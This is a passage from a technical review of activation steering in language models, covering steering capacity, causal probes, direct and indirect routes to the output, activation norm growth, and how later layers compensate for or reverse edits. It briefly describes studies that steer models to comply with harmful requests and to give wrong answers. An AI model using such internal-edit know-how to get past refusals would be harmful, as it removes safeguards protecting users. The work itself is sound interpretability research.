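The squared capacity of *v* is *v*ᵀ*Gv*. Luo and colleagues use this same kind of sensitivity to put steering vectors on a common scale. The output is most sensitive along the eigenvectors of *G* with the largest eigenvalues, and an iterative method can find these without storing the whole matrix.

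In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Mean differences for 50 concepts had 26% more capacity than linear probe directions and 90% more than random directions. This is consistent with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that their best truthfulness detectors steered more weakly.

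Shafran and Geva then steered with mean differences in 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment reversed it, and the vector suppressed its own concept. This reversal follows from the formula for a very small push whenever alignment is negative. The experiment is evidence that the formula also gives the right sign for pushes of the size they used.

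Alignment also varied a lot between contexts. Shafran and Geva separately computed the direction that best promotes a concept at each position. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. They became more similar with depth, but in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. A direction taken from one context had at most 40% of the alignment of the best local direction in another. A fixed direction therefore doesn't seem most likely to be misaligned in late layers.

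### Probes restricted to directions that matter

Shafran and Geva used capacity to build detectors that steer better. They averaged *G* over the training examples and kept its 128 leading eigenvectors. They trained a linear probe in the usual way, but projected its weights onto the span of these eigenvectors after every training step. The resulting "causal probe" can't rely on information in directions that barely affect the output.

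A language model rated the steered text for the concept and for fluency, and the two ratings were combined to compare the methods. Causal probes had a median improvement over ordinary probes of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, so most of the information used for detection was also available in directions that influence the output. Causal probes often steered about as well as the mean difference, which takes much less computation, so they are most useful when the same direction must both detect the concept and steer the model.

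Restricting a probe in this way doesn't ensure that it pushes behaviour in the right direction, because *v* and −*v* have the same capacity. An inverted vector with a strong effect could easily pass the test. Only the sign of the alignment distinguishes the two vectors, and alignment has to be measured in the context where the vector will be used.

Shafran and Geva tried this too. Before generating each new word, they predicted the signed effect at every token position and steered only the quarter of positions with the highest predictions. Compared with steering the same number of random positions, this improved the combined score in 19 of 20 model-layer pairs, by 44% on average. Steering the positions with the lowest predictions reduced it by 15.5%.

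## How does an added direction travel from its layer to the output?

A steering vector affects the output directly, because an unchanged copy of it stays in the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Adding the vector at a late layer leaves few layers for the indirect effect, which can weaken the overall steering effect or change its sign.

### A formula for small edits

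Suppose that we add α*v* to the residual stream after layer ℓ, at the last token only. For a small edit, the propensity *m* changes by about

$$\Delta m \approx \alpha\, g^{\top} J_\ell\, v$$

The matrix *J*_ℓ, the Jacobian of the remaining layers, converts a small change at layer ℓ into a change in the final residual stream. Unlike the *J* in the capacity formula, it leaves out the final rescaling and the unembedding. The output gradient *g* includes those two steps and gives the change in *m* per unit change in each entry of the final residual stream.

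Each layer adds its response to what it receives, so *J*_ℓ is the identity matrix *I* plus a matrix *K*_ℓ that contains all the later responses. The formula then splits into the two routes:

$$\Delta m \approx \underbrace{\alpha\, g^{\top} v}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\alpha\, g^{\top} K_\ell\, v}_{\text{indirect}}$$

Many models use a form of rescaling called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. For these models,

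$$g = \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert h^{(L)}\rVert}\,\big(I - \hat h \hat h^{\top}\big)\,\big(\gamma \odot (w_+ - w_-)\big)$$

Here *h*^(L) is the final residual stream, ĥ is the same vector scaled to length 1, *d* is its number of entries, and *w*₊ and *w*₋ are the unembedding rows of the two answers. The learned weights γ multiply the difference between the rows entry by entry. The direct effect is inversely proportional to the length of the final residual stream. Any part of *v* that lies along the residual stream has no direct effect, because rescaling removes it.

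For a given vector and input, the direct term doesn't depend on ℓ, so the unchanged copy contributes the same amount whether it enters at layer 5 or layer 25. Any change with depth comes from *K*_ℓ, which is zero after the last layer.

The sign of the total effect can change from one input to another. Suppose the direct effect is −1 per unit of α, and one neuron in layer 20 responds to *v* by adding 3 per unit, but only on inputs that activate it. The total effect is then +2 per unit on those inputs and −1 on all others.

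| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| *v* added at layer 12 | +2 | −1 |
| *v* added at layer 25 | −1 | −1 |

At layer 12, the vector has the intended effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. On inputs that activate the neuron, moving the same vector to layer 25 reverses its effect. Direct and indirect effects with opposite signs are therefore enough to cause a late-layer reversal. If the direct effect were zero, the late edit would have no effect.

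*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* shows that the sign of steering's effect can depend on the input. Its experiment kept the task the same but swapped which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reported averages imply that steering raised the correct label's score relative to the other label's by about 0.8 under one assignment and lowered it by about 1.4 under the other. Most of the effect was a push towards one label, regardless of which answer it stood for.

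### Stronger edits

The formula is a straight-line approximation. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), the terms it leaves out grow with the square of the edit's size. Including the first of them gives

$$\Delta m \approx a\alpha + b\alpha^2$$

where *a* is *g*ᵀ*J*_ℓ*v* and *b* is half the second derivative of *m* along *v*. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses second derivatives of this kind to limit how far steering can move the output probabilities.

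Since α² is positive for both signs of α, the second term changes the score in the same direction whether we add or subtract the vector. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 2, the score changes by −0.5 at α = −0.5, by 0 at α = −1 and by +1.5 at α = −1.5. Luikham's deception scores also fell and then rose as the subtraction grew stronger. This is only a resemblance, because a judge's rating isn't a logit difference and describing edits that strong probably requires more terms.

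*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* attributes the curvature of its steering loss mainly to the Jacobian of the later layers, not to the behaviour being steered. If that is right, a layer where the straight-line approximation breaks down early for one behaviour is also risky for steering others. One remedy is to keep recalculating the Jacobian, as *Activation Flow* (2026) does at every point on the path to a chosen set of logits.

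*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* directly tests how badly the small-edit formula can fail in practice, using function vectors for changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and for English-to-Spanish translation in Llama 3.1 8B. The scores below compare each edit with a reference procedure that copies in activations from a correctly prompted run at every later layer. A score of 1 means that the edit improved the correct answer's margin over the alternative by as much as the reference did.

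| Edit | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual layer | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| The same vector without its first-order component | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| A different direction with the same first-order effect | 0.10 | −0.14 |
| Function vector added only after the final layer | −0.03 | 0.06 |

The formula predicts no effect for the second row and equal effects for the first and third, but both predictions are wrong. These vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change in the activation, so it isn't surprising that a formula for small edits doesn't describe them. The paper calls the test inconclusive because rounding left a mismatch in vector length of about one part in 10,000, ten times the preset limit. That error seems too small to explain such large differences.

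For strong edits, the exact expression replaces the gradient at the starting point with its average along the whole path from *h* to *h* + α*v*:

$$\Delta m = \alpha\, v^{\top}\int_0^1 \nabla_h\, m(h + s\alpha v)\,ds$$

The gradient can change sign along the path, so the sign of the effect at small α is no guarantee at large α.

### Which route carries the effect?

A vector added only after the final layer can reach the output just by the direct route, and adding it there had almost no effect in either model in the table above (both confidence intervals include zero). Nearly all of the function vectors' influence therefore came from how later layers responded to them.

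*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), a study of models that choose between software tools, also found limited overlap between steering directions and the direct route to the output. The average cosine similarity between a steering direction and the unembedding row for the first token of the target tool's name was 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.24 in Qwen 3 4B. This means that only about 4% and 6% of the vector's squared length lies along that row, and most of the vector doesn't directly favour the token. The direct effect can still be large, because even a small component can change a logit substantially.

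Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the indirect route for refusal. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B to refuse harmless requests and to comply with harmful ones. They ranked the connections between components by approximating the averaged gradient above with ten steps. About 10% of the connections after the steered layer were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect on the logits.

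An attention head has a pattern, which sets how much it takes from each token, and values, which are the content it takes. Cheng and colleagues blocked different parts of the route and measured how much of the steering effect disappeared:

| Intervention during steering | Average loss of effect |
|---|---|
| Keep all attention patterns as they were without steering | 9% |
| Keep all attention values as they were without steering | 64% |
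| Remove the steering vector from the inputs to the values | 47% |
| Remove the steering vector from the inputs to the MLPs | 45% |

The losses don't add up to 100% because the routes overlap. For example, an MLP can respond to something that an attention head has already passed on.

The attention patterns matter so little here because Cheng and colleagues add the vector at every token, and a head's attention weights always sum to 1. Apart from rescaling, the head therefore passes on the same transformed copy of the vector wherever it attends. The pattern would probably matter more if the vector were added at only one token.

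Some responses worked against the steering. One head in layer 17 of Gemma pushed the logits away from the steered behaviour, much like the inverted heads that Torop and colleagues found. The total effect of steering at a given layer is the sum of helpful and harmful contributions, and moving the edit past a layer removes both kinds of contribution from that layer. Some harmful contributions may actively compensate for the edit.

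Cheng and colleagues also compared three kinds of refusal vector at the same layer in Gemma and Llama. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more. So the routes seem to depend more on the model and the layer than on the exact vector. The study covers only refusal, at one well-chosen layer per model, so it doesn't show what happens to these routes when the vector is added at a later layer.

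### Adding a vector and subtracting it again

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tested whether the model quickly converts a steering vector into another internal signal and no longer depends on the original copy. It added a function vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place everything the layers in between had written. If those layers had already done the conversion, the steering effect should have survived the subtraction.

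The test used 14 vectors, seven in each model, taken from four word tasks such as translation. In all 14 cases, subtracting the added vector early eliminated its task-specific effect. The earliest subtraction that left much of the effect in place came between layers 22 and 24 of Qwen's 28, and between layers 18 and 25 of Llama's 32. The effect therefore depends on the original copy of the vector through much of the network, even though adding that copy only at the end does almost nothing.

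The small-edit formula suggests another way to read the result. If *E*_ℓ is the effect of adding the vector at layer ℓ, then adding it at ℓ and subtracting it at a later layer *k* leaves

$$E_\ell - E_k$$

If no effect remains after the subtraction, *E*_k is about as large as *E*_ℓ, so the vector would have worked equally well at layer *k*. *E*_k is small when most of the effect remains. On this reading, the experiment is a layer sweep with a fixed vector, and it locates the point where late edits begin to fail. It could also reveal late-layer reversal, because subtracting the vector at layer *k* would leave a larger effect than the original one if *E*_k were negative. The vectors are far too long for this arithmetic to be exact, but adding the vector at layer *k* alone would check the result.

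The effect that remains after a late subtraction could include a more general disturbance, and may not reflect a representation of the task. Other directions of matched size had begun to affect the answer much earlier, from blocks 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama. The paper does not claim to have found a lasting task signal.

### What can a late edit still do?

A direction added at a late layer can affect the output directly or through the few layers that remain. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* shows that, for mathematical reasoning, training can find vectors that use both routes well. The study used reinforcement learning to train one vector at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the rest of the model frozen.

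In Qwen, the vector at the last layer closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one. It worked mostly by influencing the first word of the answer. The token it favoured most was "To", whose probability rose most at the start of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without steering, improved accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

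A direct push on a single logit can change a whole answer when the choice of that token matters, because the model takes each token it generates as input for the next ones. Once the model has generated "To", that token passes through all the layers and influences everything that follows.

In Llama, the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap. It mainly promoted "Step", again at the start of the answer. When the model always chose its most likely token, putting "Step" in the prompt worked better than the vector. A constant vector keeps promoting the same token after the first word, where this may do harm.

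When added one layer earlier, the vector can also act through the final layer's MLP and attention heads. In Qwen, adding it after the attention step preserved more than half of its benefit, and letting it also enter the values of a single head recovered the rest. In Llama, skipping attention preserved about 70% of the benefit, and no single head accounted for the remainder. The few remaining components were enough for the vector to promote not only an opening word but also words for processes, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", and symbols that begin code comments.

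A vector added at an early layer changes the activations at later layers, but in a different direction from the vectors that work there. The study measured this change at each subsequent layer. In Qwen, the change was similar for all tokens one layer after the edit, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the mean change. This similarity declined with distance but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again towards the final layers. However, the change was nearly perpendicular to the vectors that training had found for the later layers.

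Perpendicular vectors can still produce the same behaviour, so the researchers also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the original ones. Neither new vector performed as well as the original, which makes it more likely that the layers use different mechanisms.

### How large is the edit compared with the activation?

In most current models, each attention and MLP step rescales its input before using it. The response to an edit therefore depends on how far the edit turns the activation, not on the edit's length alone. Suppose that *v* has length 5 and is perpendicular to the activation, which has length 20 at an early layer and 100 at a late one:

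| | Activation of length 20 | Activation of length 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of *v* relative to the activation | 25% | 5% |
| Change in the activation's direction | 14° | 3° |
| α needed for a relative length of 25% | 1 | 5 |

Activations tend to grow with depth because layers add to the residual stream. When a layer adds an update *u*, the squared length becomes

$$\lVert h + u\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\,h^{\top}u + \lVert u\rVert^2$$

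Adding *u* to *h* increases the norm of *h* unless *u* points far enough against it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that addition alone therefore favours growth in the norm unless the updates systematically oppose the existing vector.

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, likewise report that activations get longer with depth. *Angular Steering* (2025) found roughly exponential growth in every model it tested, but the pattern differed even among models of the same family. A rule for adjusting α in one model may therefore not work for others in its family.

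Activation length can also jump suddenly between layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a length of about 75 at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B and about 188 at layer 24. Its experiments used features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate directions. Steering strengths were scaled to activation length, so the same settings pushed 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. At layer 36 of the 9-billion-parameter model, most features needed a stronger push than any tested. A sweep that recorded only success or failure would count both the excessive push and the insufficient one as late-layer failures.

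The paper attributes the incoherence at layer 24 to the larger steering vector. But if the vector grew in proportion to the activations, it was still the same fraction of their length. Either the measured length wasn't typical of the steered tokens, or a vector of the same relative size disrupts late layers more.

The usual correction is to set the strength relative to the activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this separately for each token:

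$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v$$

Here v̂ is the steering direction scaled to length 1, so α = 0.2 always means an edit one fifth as long as the activation. Raj's measure of relative strength uses the layer's average activation length instead, so an unusually short activation gets a relatively large edit.

Relative strength is a useful guide to side effects. Across the interventions that Raj selected under the three-point limit on capability loss, it had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the increase in prediction error on Wikipedia text. However, layers are not equally steerable at equal relative strength. In Raj's comparison under that condition, one behaviour's vector still influenced other behaviours most near the middle of the network.

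Multiplying α by a positive factor also can't change the sign of the small-edit formula, or make up for the missing responses of layers before the one where the vector is added. It does change the balance between the two routes. The direct effect depends on the length of the final residual stream, not on the activation's length where the vector is added. In the table, raising α from 1 to 5 to match the early layer's relative strength makes the direct effect five times as large. A sweep at equal relative strength therefore gives the direct route more weight as activations grow. If the direct effect has the wrong sign, such a sweep could reveal a reversal that would be too small to notice at a fixed α.

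At extreme strengths, the direct effect dominates at any layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the later layers' total contribution stays bounded because those layers rescale their inputs, while α*v* keeps growing. A vector with a helpful indirect effect and a harmful direct effect could therefore work at moderate strength and reverse at high strength. In their experiments at α = 200, vectors from middle and late layers favoured words more closely related to the concept than vectors from early layers did, which suggests that the direct effect more often has the right sign in middle and late layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a related idea, applying the unembedding to intermediate activations to predict which layers will respond to steering.

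An activation's length and direction also affect the output differently. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) turned activations towards a concept by a fixed amount and then varied only their length. Changing the length had little effect on scores for the steered task but greatly affected perplexity. After a large turn, longer activations damaged the text less. Restoring every steered activation to its original length is therefore not always the safest choice.

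### Edits at earlier tokens

So far, the edit has been at the token whose final activation produces the next word. An edit at an earlier token has no direct route to that word, because the unembedding at the current position reads only the current position's residual stream. Attention has to carry the change across. If an experimenter edits several positions *t*, the small-edit formula becomes

$$\Delta m \approx \alpha \sum_t g^{\top} J_\ell^{(t)}\, v$$

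where each matrix describes how a change at position *t* affects the final residual stream at the current position. Only the current position's matrix contains the identity. After the last attention step, the matrices for all earlier positions are zero, so edits there can't affect the next word at any strength.

In practice, the influence of earlier tokens can fade much sooner. *Line of Sight* steered LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a model that describes images, by adding vectors at all the image tokens. The vectors came from 50 random pairs of image classes and were meant to make the model describe an object of one class when shown the other. Early edits could be flexible. When the picture showed hay bales on a farm and the target was pizza, the model kept the outdoor setting and described a picnic.

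Edits at deeper layers had less effect, apparently because later layers no longer use the image tokens. Setting those tokens' activations to zero in early layers ruined the descriptions, but doing so after layer 12 hardly affected their coherence. A coherence score can't fully confirm this explanation, since a fluent description of the wrong object would also score well. Checking whether the model still named the right object would be a stricter test.

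The researchers also built steering vectors from differences between the unembedding rows for the two class names. At the image tokens, these worked no better than random vectors. The lack of a direct route to the output helps explain why. A word's unembedding row raises that word's logit when it is present at the position that produces the word, but at an image token it can affect the output only through later attention heads, which may not use it.

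## Do later layers undo the change?

A steering effect can shrink before it reaches the output through passive fading or active compensation. In passive fading, the added vector becomes a smaller share of the residual stream as the stream grows, or no later component uses the vector's direction. In active compensation, later layers respond to the edit by changing their outputs in ways that oppose it. Either could make steering fail, but reversal would require compensation that more than cancels the steering effect.

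### How to tell fading from compensation

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the difference between the steered and unsteered streams after a later layer *k* is

$$\Delta h^{(k)} = \alpha v + \sum_{\ell < j \le k} \Delta u_j$$

where Δ*u*ⱼ is the change in what layer *j* writes. The first term never shrinks. If the part of the difference that lies along *v* gets smaller, some layers must be writing less along *v* than they did without steering.

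Other common measurements don't support that inference. The cosine similarity between steered and unsteered activations can return to 1 just because the layers add a lot of identical content to both. A probe's reading at a later layer can return to normal because the probe measures a different direction from the one that was added.

The most direct test runs the model twice with the same edit. In the first run, the experimenter freezes the outputs of all later attention heads and MLPs at their unsteered values, which leaves only the direct effect. In the second, the later layers respond freely. Some possible results, as changes in propensity:

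| Later layers frozen | Later layers free | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | A weak push, with no net compensation |
| +2 | +0.5 | Partial compensation |
| +2 | −1 | Overcompensation, which reverses the effect |

Most steering studies report only the free run. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) also tracked an added concept vector through Llama 3.1 8B. After they added it at layer 2, the difference along the vector shrank roughly exponentially over the following layers. By the arithmetic above, later layers must have added something in the opposite direction. Repeating the test with random vectors would show whether this response depends on the concept.

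An edit can also change direction without being removed. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (*Steering Awareness*, 2025) fine-tuned models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. In Gemma 2 9B, they added vectors at layer 28 and measured the resulting change in activations at layer 41, the last layer. The change had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 to the original vector, but a single linear map (plus a constant) predicted it with a similarity of 0.85. The map worked nearly as well without the fine-tuning. So the later layers transform an added vector in a fairly regular way, and a falling similarity to *v* may mean that they are using it in further computation.

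### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Researchers first studied compensation by removing parts of a model rather than by steering it. In 2022, a study of GPT-2 Small found "backup" attention heads that took over a task when other heads were disabled. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt, then compared the drop in the top answer's logit due directly to that change with the actual drop.

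The actual loss was often much smaller. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than usual. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, also lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted it was removed. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

A backup head compensates when a signal is missing, so it might weaken an edit that subtracts a concept, but there is no reason to expect it to weaken one that adds a concept. Erasure, the suppression by late MLPs, could weaken both kinds of edit because it grows and shrinks with the signal.

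Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that later layers compensate when a single attention head is removed, in several model families and on general text. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing a useful head improved the prediction. Much of the repair by the last MLP came from a few neurons, which differed between prompts. In one test, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. If the same neurons respond to steering, how strongly they counteract it could vary just as much between inputs.

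They also ran an experiment closer to steering, adding a head's own output back to its input. Some heads then contributed less to the correct token, and the reduction grew with the amount added, while other heads contributed more. So at least some heads oppose an added signal, although the signal here was the head's own output rather than a concept vector.

Part of self-repair needs no attention head or MLP at all. Removing a head usually shortens the final residual stream, so the final rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. For a steering vector added after the last layer, the same formula gives

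$$\Delta m = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)m + \frac{S}{S'}\,\alpha d$$

where *S* and *S*′ are the scaling factors before and after the edit, *m* is the original propensity and *d* is the direct effect per unit of α at the original scale. Suppose that *m* is 5, α*d* is 0.4, and *v* is perpendicular to the residual stream and half as long. The stream gets 12% longer, which lowers the existing propensity by 0.53, while the vector itself adds only 0.36. The score drops by 0.17 even though the direction is right.

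Subtracting the vector lowers the score even more, by 0.89. Trying both signs would therefore show that the direction still works as intended and that the change in length causes the drop. The frozen run described above should also hold this scaling factor fixed, or it will mix the two effects.

### How a suppressing head could reverse a boost

In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 Small. If earlier layers already favour a token, and that token has appeared earlier in the text, such a head lowers its logit. Multiple-choice steering tests meet the second condition, because the answer letters appear in the question. A reversal could then happen as follows:

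1. The steering vector raises the logit of answer (A) by 1, as intended.
2. A later copy-suppression head detects that the residual stream now favours "A" and finds the same letter in the question.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "A". If it lowers it by 0.7, the net effect of steering is +0.3.
4. If the head lowers it by 1.5 instead, the net effect is −0.5, and steering towards (A) makes (A) less likely.

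This is a hypothesis, and no known study has traced a reversed steering effect to a suppressing head. The evidence for each step comes from other settings, and the fourth step has the least support. In the Chinchilla model, compensation was on average smaller than the direct effect at every layer past the 13th. Rushing and Nanda saw overshooting on single tokens, which makes reversal on single inputs more plausible than reversal of a whole direction.

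The closest evidence from steering comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that a head in layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B pushed against the refusal vector. The head reduced the vector's effect, but steering still worked. A direct test of the hypothesis would be to disable such a head on anti-steerable inputs and check whether the sign of the effect returns to normal.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

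Layers may also compensate for each other when a model is running normally. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, but layers further apart did not. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern.

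A negative similarity could arise because both layers respond to the same earlier signal. To rule this out, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the missing contribution, mostly early in the network. Between removal and doubling, the response was close to linear.

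The opposition was also selective. For a small change Δ along certain directions, the next layer's response is approximately λΔ, which leaves

$$\Delta + \lambda\Delta = (1+\lambda)\,\Delta$$

When λ is −1, the next layer removes the change completely. A value of 0.5 increases the change by half, and a value below −1 would reverse it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues estimated λ for the fifty directions that contributed most to a layer's output. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the values clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer removed nearly all of the change along some directions and increased it along others. The fifty directions account for only a little over 15% of the output's variance, so these results describe only part of the layer's output.

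Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering along sparse autoencoder features sometimes needs extreme strengths. The next layer's ability to correct begins to weaken once the previous layer's contribution is more than doubled, so very strong steering could survive. They did not test this with steering vectors. A mean difference might be corrected less than a single layer's output, because it includes contributions from many earlier layers that have already survived correction. Measuring λ along steering vectors that work and ones that fail would be a fairly easy way to find out.

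### An edit that disappeared within a few layers

*Stories in Space*, published in May 2026, seems to show later layers undoing the change. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and asked it after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was, on a scale from 0 to 10. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations, then used the probes' weights as steering vectors.

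Adding one of these vectors at a single layer didn't change the ratings. When Bigelow and colleagues steered towards happiness at layer 8, probes showed the intended change there, but it disappeared within a few layers. When they steered at all layers from 7 to 14, the change persisted to the output. They conclude that later layers corrected the single-layer edit.

One would also expect this result from a weak push along a poor direction. If the strength at each layer stayed the same, steering at eight layers added about eight times as much in total as steering at one. *CircuitSteer* (2026) likewise adds vectors at several successive layers and says this prevents the residual stream from recovering between them. But unless the total push is the same, success with many edits doesn't show that a single edit failed because the residual stream recovered.

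Each layer has its own probe, which adds another uncertainty. Suppose the probe directions at layers 8 and 12 have a cosine similarity of 0.2. Adding a vector of length 5 along the layer 8 direction moves the activation by only 1 along the layer 12 direction. At layer 12, 80% of the edit would seem to have disappeared, even if no layer had changed its output in response to the edit.

Bigelow and colleagues also found that mean differences worked when added at just one layer, so later layers in this model evidently don't erase every single-layer edit. The probe's direction may have had less influence on the output, which fits the earlier finding that good detectors are often weak steering vectors, or the mean difference may have been a larger edit. The disappearing edit is therefore compatible with repair but doesn't demonstrate it. Adding the same total amount at one layer, and tracking the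 difference along the original vector instead of the probe readings, would help to test whether repair occurs.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Recovery over a whole answer is different from compensation within one pass through the layers, because the model can write something irrelevant and then respond to its own text. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied such recovery in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering them at every generated token towards an unrelated feature from a sparse autoencoder.

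In one example, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The other four models restarted and improved in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the 7,892 answers contained a restart. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so these figures exclude any unannounced return to the topic.

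McKenzie and colleagues then looked for internal features connected with the restarts. They compared prompts paired with their own answers against prompts paired with answers to other prompts, and found 26 features whose activity differed. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Disabling random features that were similarly active did not cause these drops. The 26 features therefore contribute to self-correction, but most of it remained without them. Roughly half were more active when the answer was on topic, so they aren't all detectors of irrelevant text.

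Much of the recovery seems to depend on the text already in the answer. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same prompts. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a correction, and continued steering makes correction harder.

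It is less clear what keeps the answer on topic after a restart. With steering still on, answers written without any opening text had an average relevance score of 8.7. Giving the model a relevant opening raised this to 30.4, and the text after natural restarts scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues infer that relevant preceding text explains only about half of the improvement. However, they took the natural restarts only from episodes in which the second attempt had beaten the first, which favours the natural restarts. A fairer comparison would also include failed restarts.

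McKenzie and colleagues report little about how recovery depends on depth. They steered Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33 of 80 because it gave better results than layer 50, where the autoencoder had been trained. They acknowledge that choosing a layer after seeing such results could introduce bias, although they made the choice before the main feature-removal experiments. The choice also complicates the comparison between models, because layer 33 is 41% of the way through the network, while they steered the smaller models at 48% to 62%. If earlier edits leave more room for correction, as the researchers suspect, this difference could explain some of the largest model's apparent advantage.

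Detecting an edit doesn't by itself help a model resist it. The models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to report steering became easier to steer towards wrong answers. In Gemma 2 9B, the steering success rate rose from 14% to 40%. One reason is that the original models often produced gibberish at high steering strengths, whereas the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer the vector steered them towards.

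### Does compensation explain late reversal?

If later layers undo edits, then an edit near the output should survive better, because fewer layers come after it. Suppose each layer removes 10% of the remaining effect. An edit followed by 20 layers then keeps 12% of its effect, and one followed by five keeps 59%. The effect does not change sign in either case.

Several of the measurements above fit this prediction. McGrath and colleagues found little compensation for changes to very late layers, and the opposition between neighbouring layers was strongest in the first two thirds of the network. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually removing noise, by changing the model's internal estimate of how far this process had got. Edits in early layers had no lasting effect, and probe readings were nearly back to normal by the final layers. Only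 extreme changes left a clear trace. For function vectors, the add-and-remove experiment in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* suggests that the original copy stays useful until late in the network, so later layers apparently don't cancel it early on.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless use compensation to explain why a model couldn't locate vectors added at late layers. They added a vector to one of ten sentences and asked the model which one it was. The model answered correctly up to 88% of the time when they added the vector at layer 2, but did no better than chance when they added it at layer 11 or later. A vector added at layer 20 passes through fewer layers that could weaken it, so compensation should have made late vectors easier to locate. Their other explanation is more convincing. Attention has to carry information from the sentence to the answer,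 and the model then needs several more layers to use it. The late vectors were also weaker relative to the activations, because all the vectors had the same length before scaling.

Overcompensation by later layers doesn't explain the pattern of reversal on its own. If an attention head in layer 28 overcorrected every change it received, it would reverse edits at both layer 12 and layer 25, while edits after layer 28 would work normally. Steering would therefore be reversed at earlier layers and have its intended effect at the final ones.

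To get late reversal, we have to assume that the middle layers amplify the vector and that a late head responds to the original vector but not to the amplified signal. For example:

| Vector added after | Direct effect | Middle layers | Head in layer 28 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | +1 | +3 | −2 | +2 |
| Layer 25 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Layer 30 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The edit at layer 12 works because the amplification outweighs the suppression. The edit at layer 25 is made after the amplification but before the suppressing head, so the head reverses it. If the head suppressed the amplified signal in the same proportion, it would write −8 against the early edit and reverse that too. No experiment has shown this combination of amplification and suppression for a steering vector.

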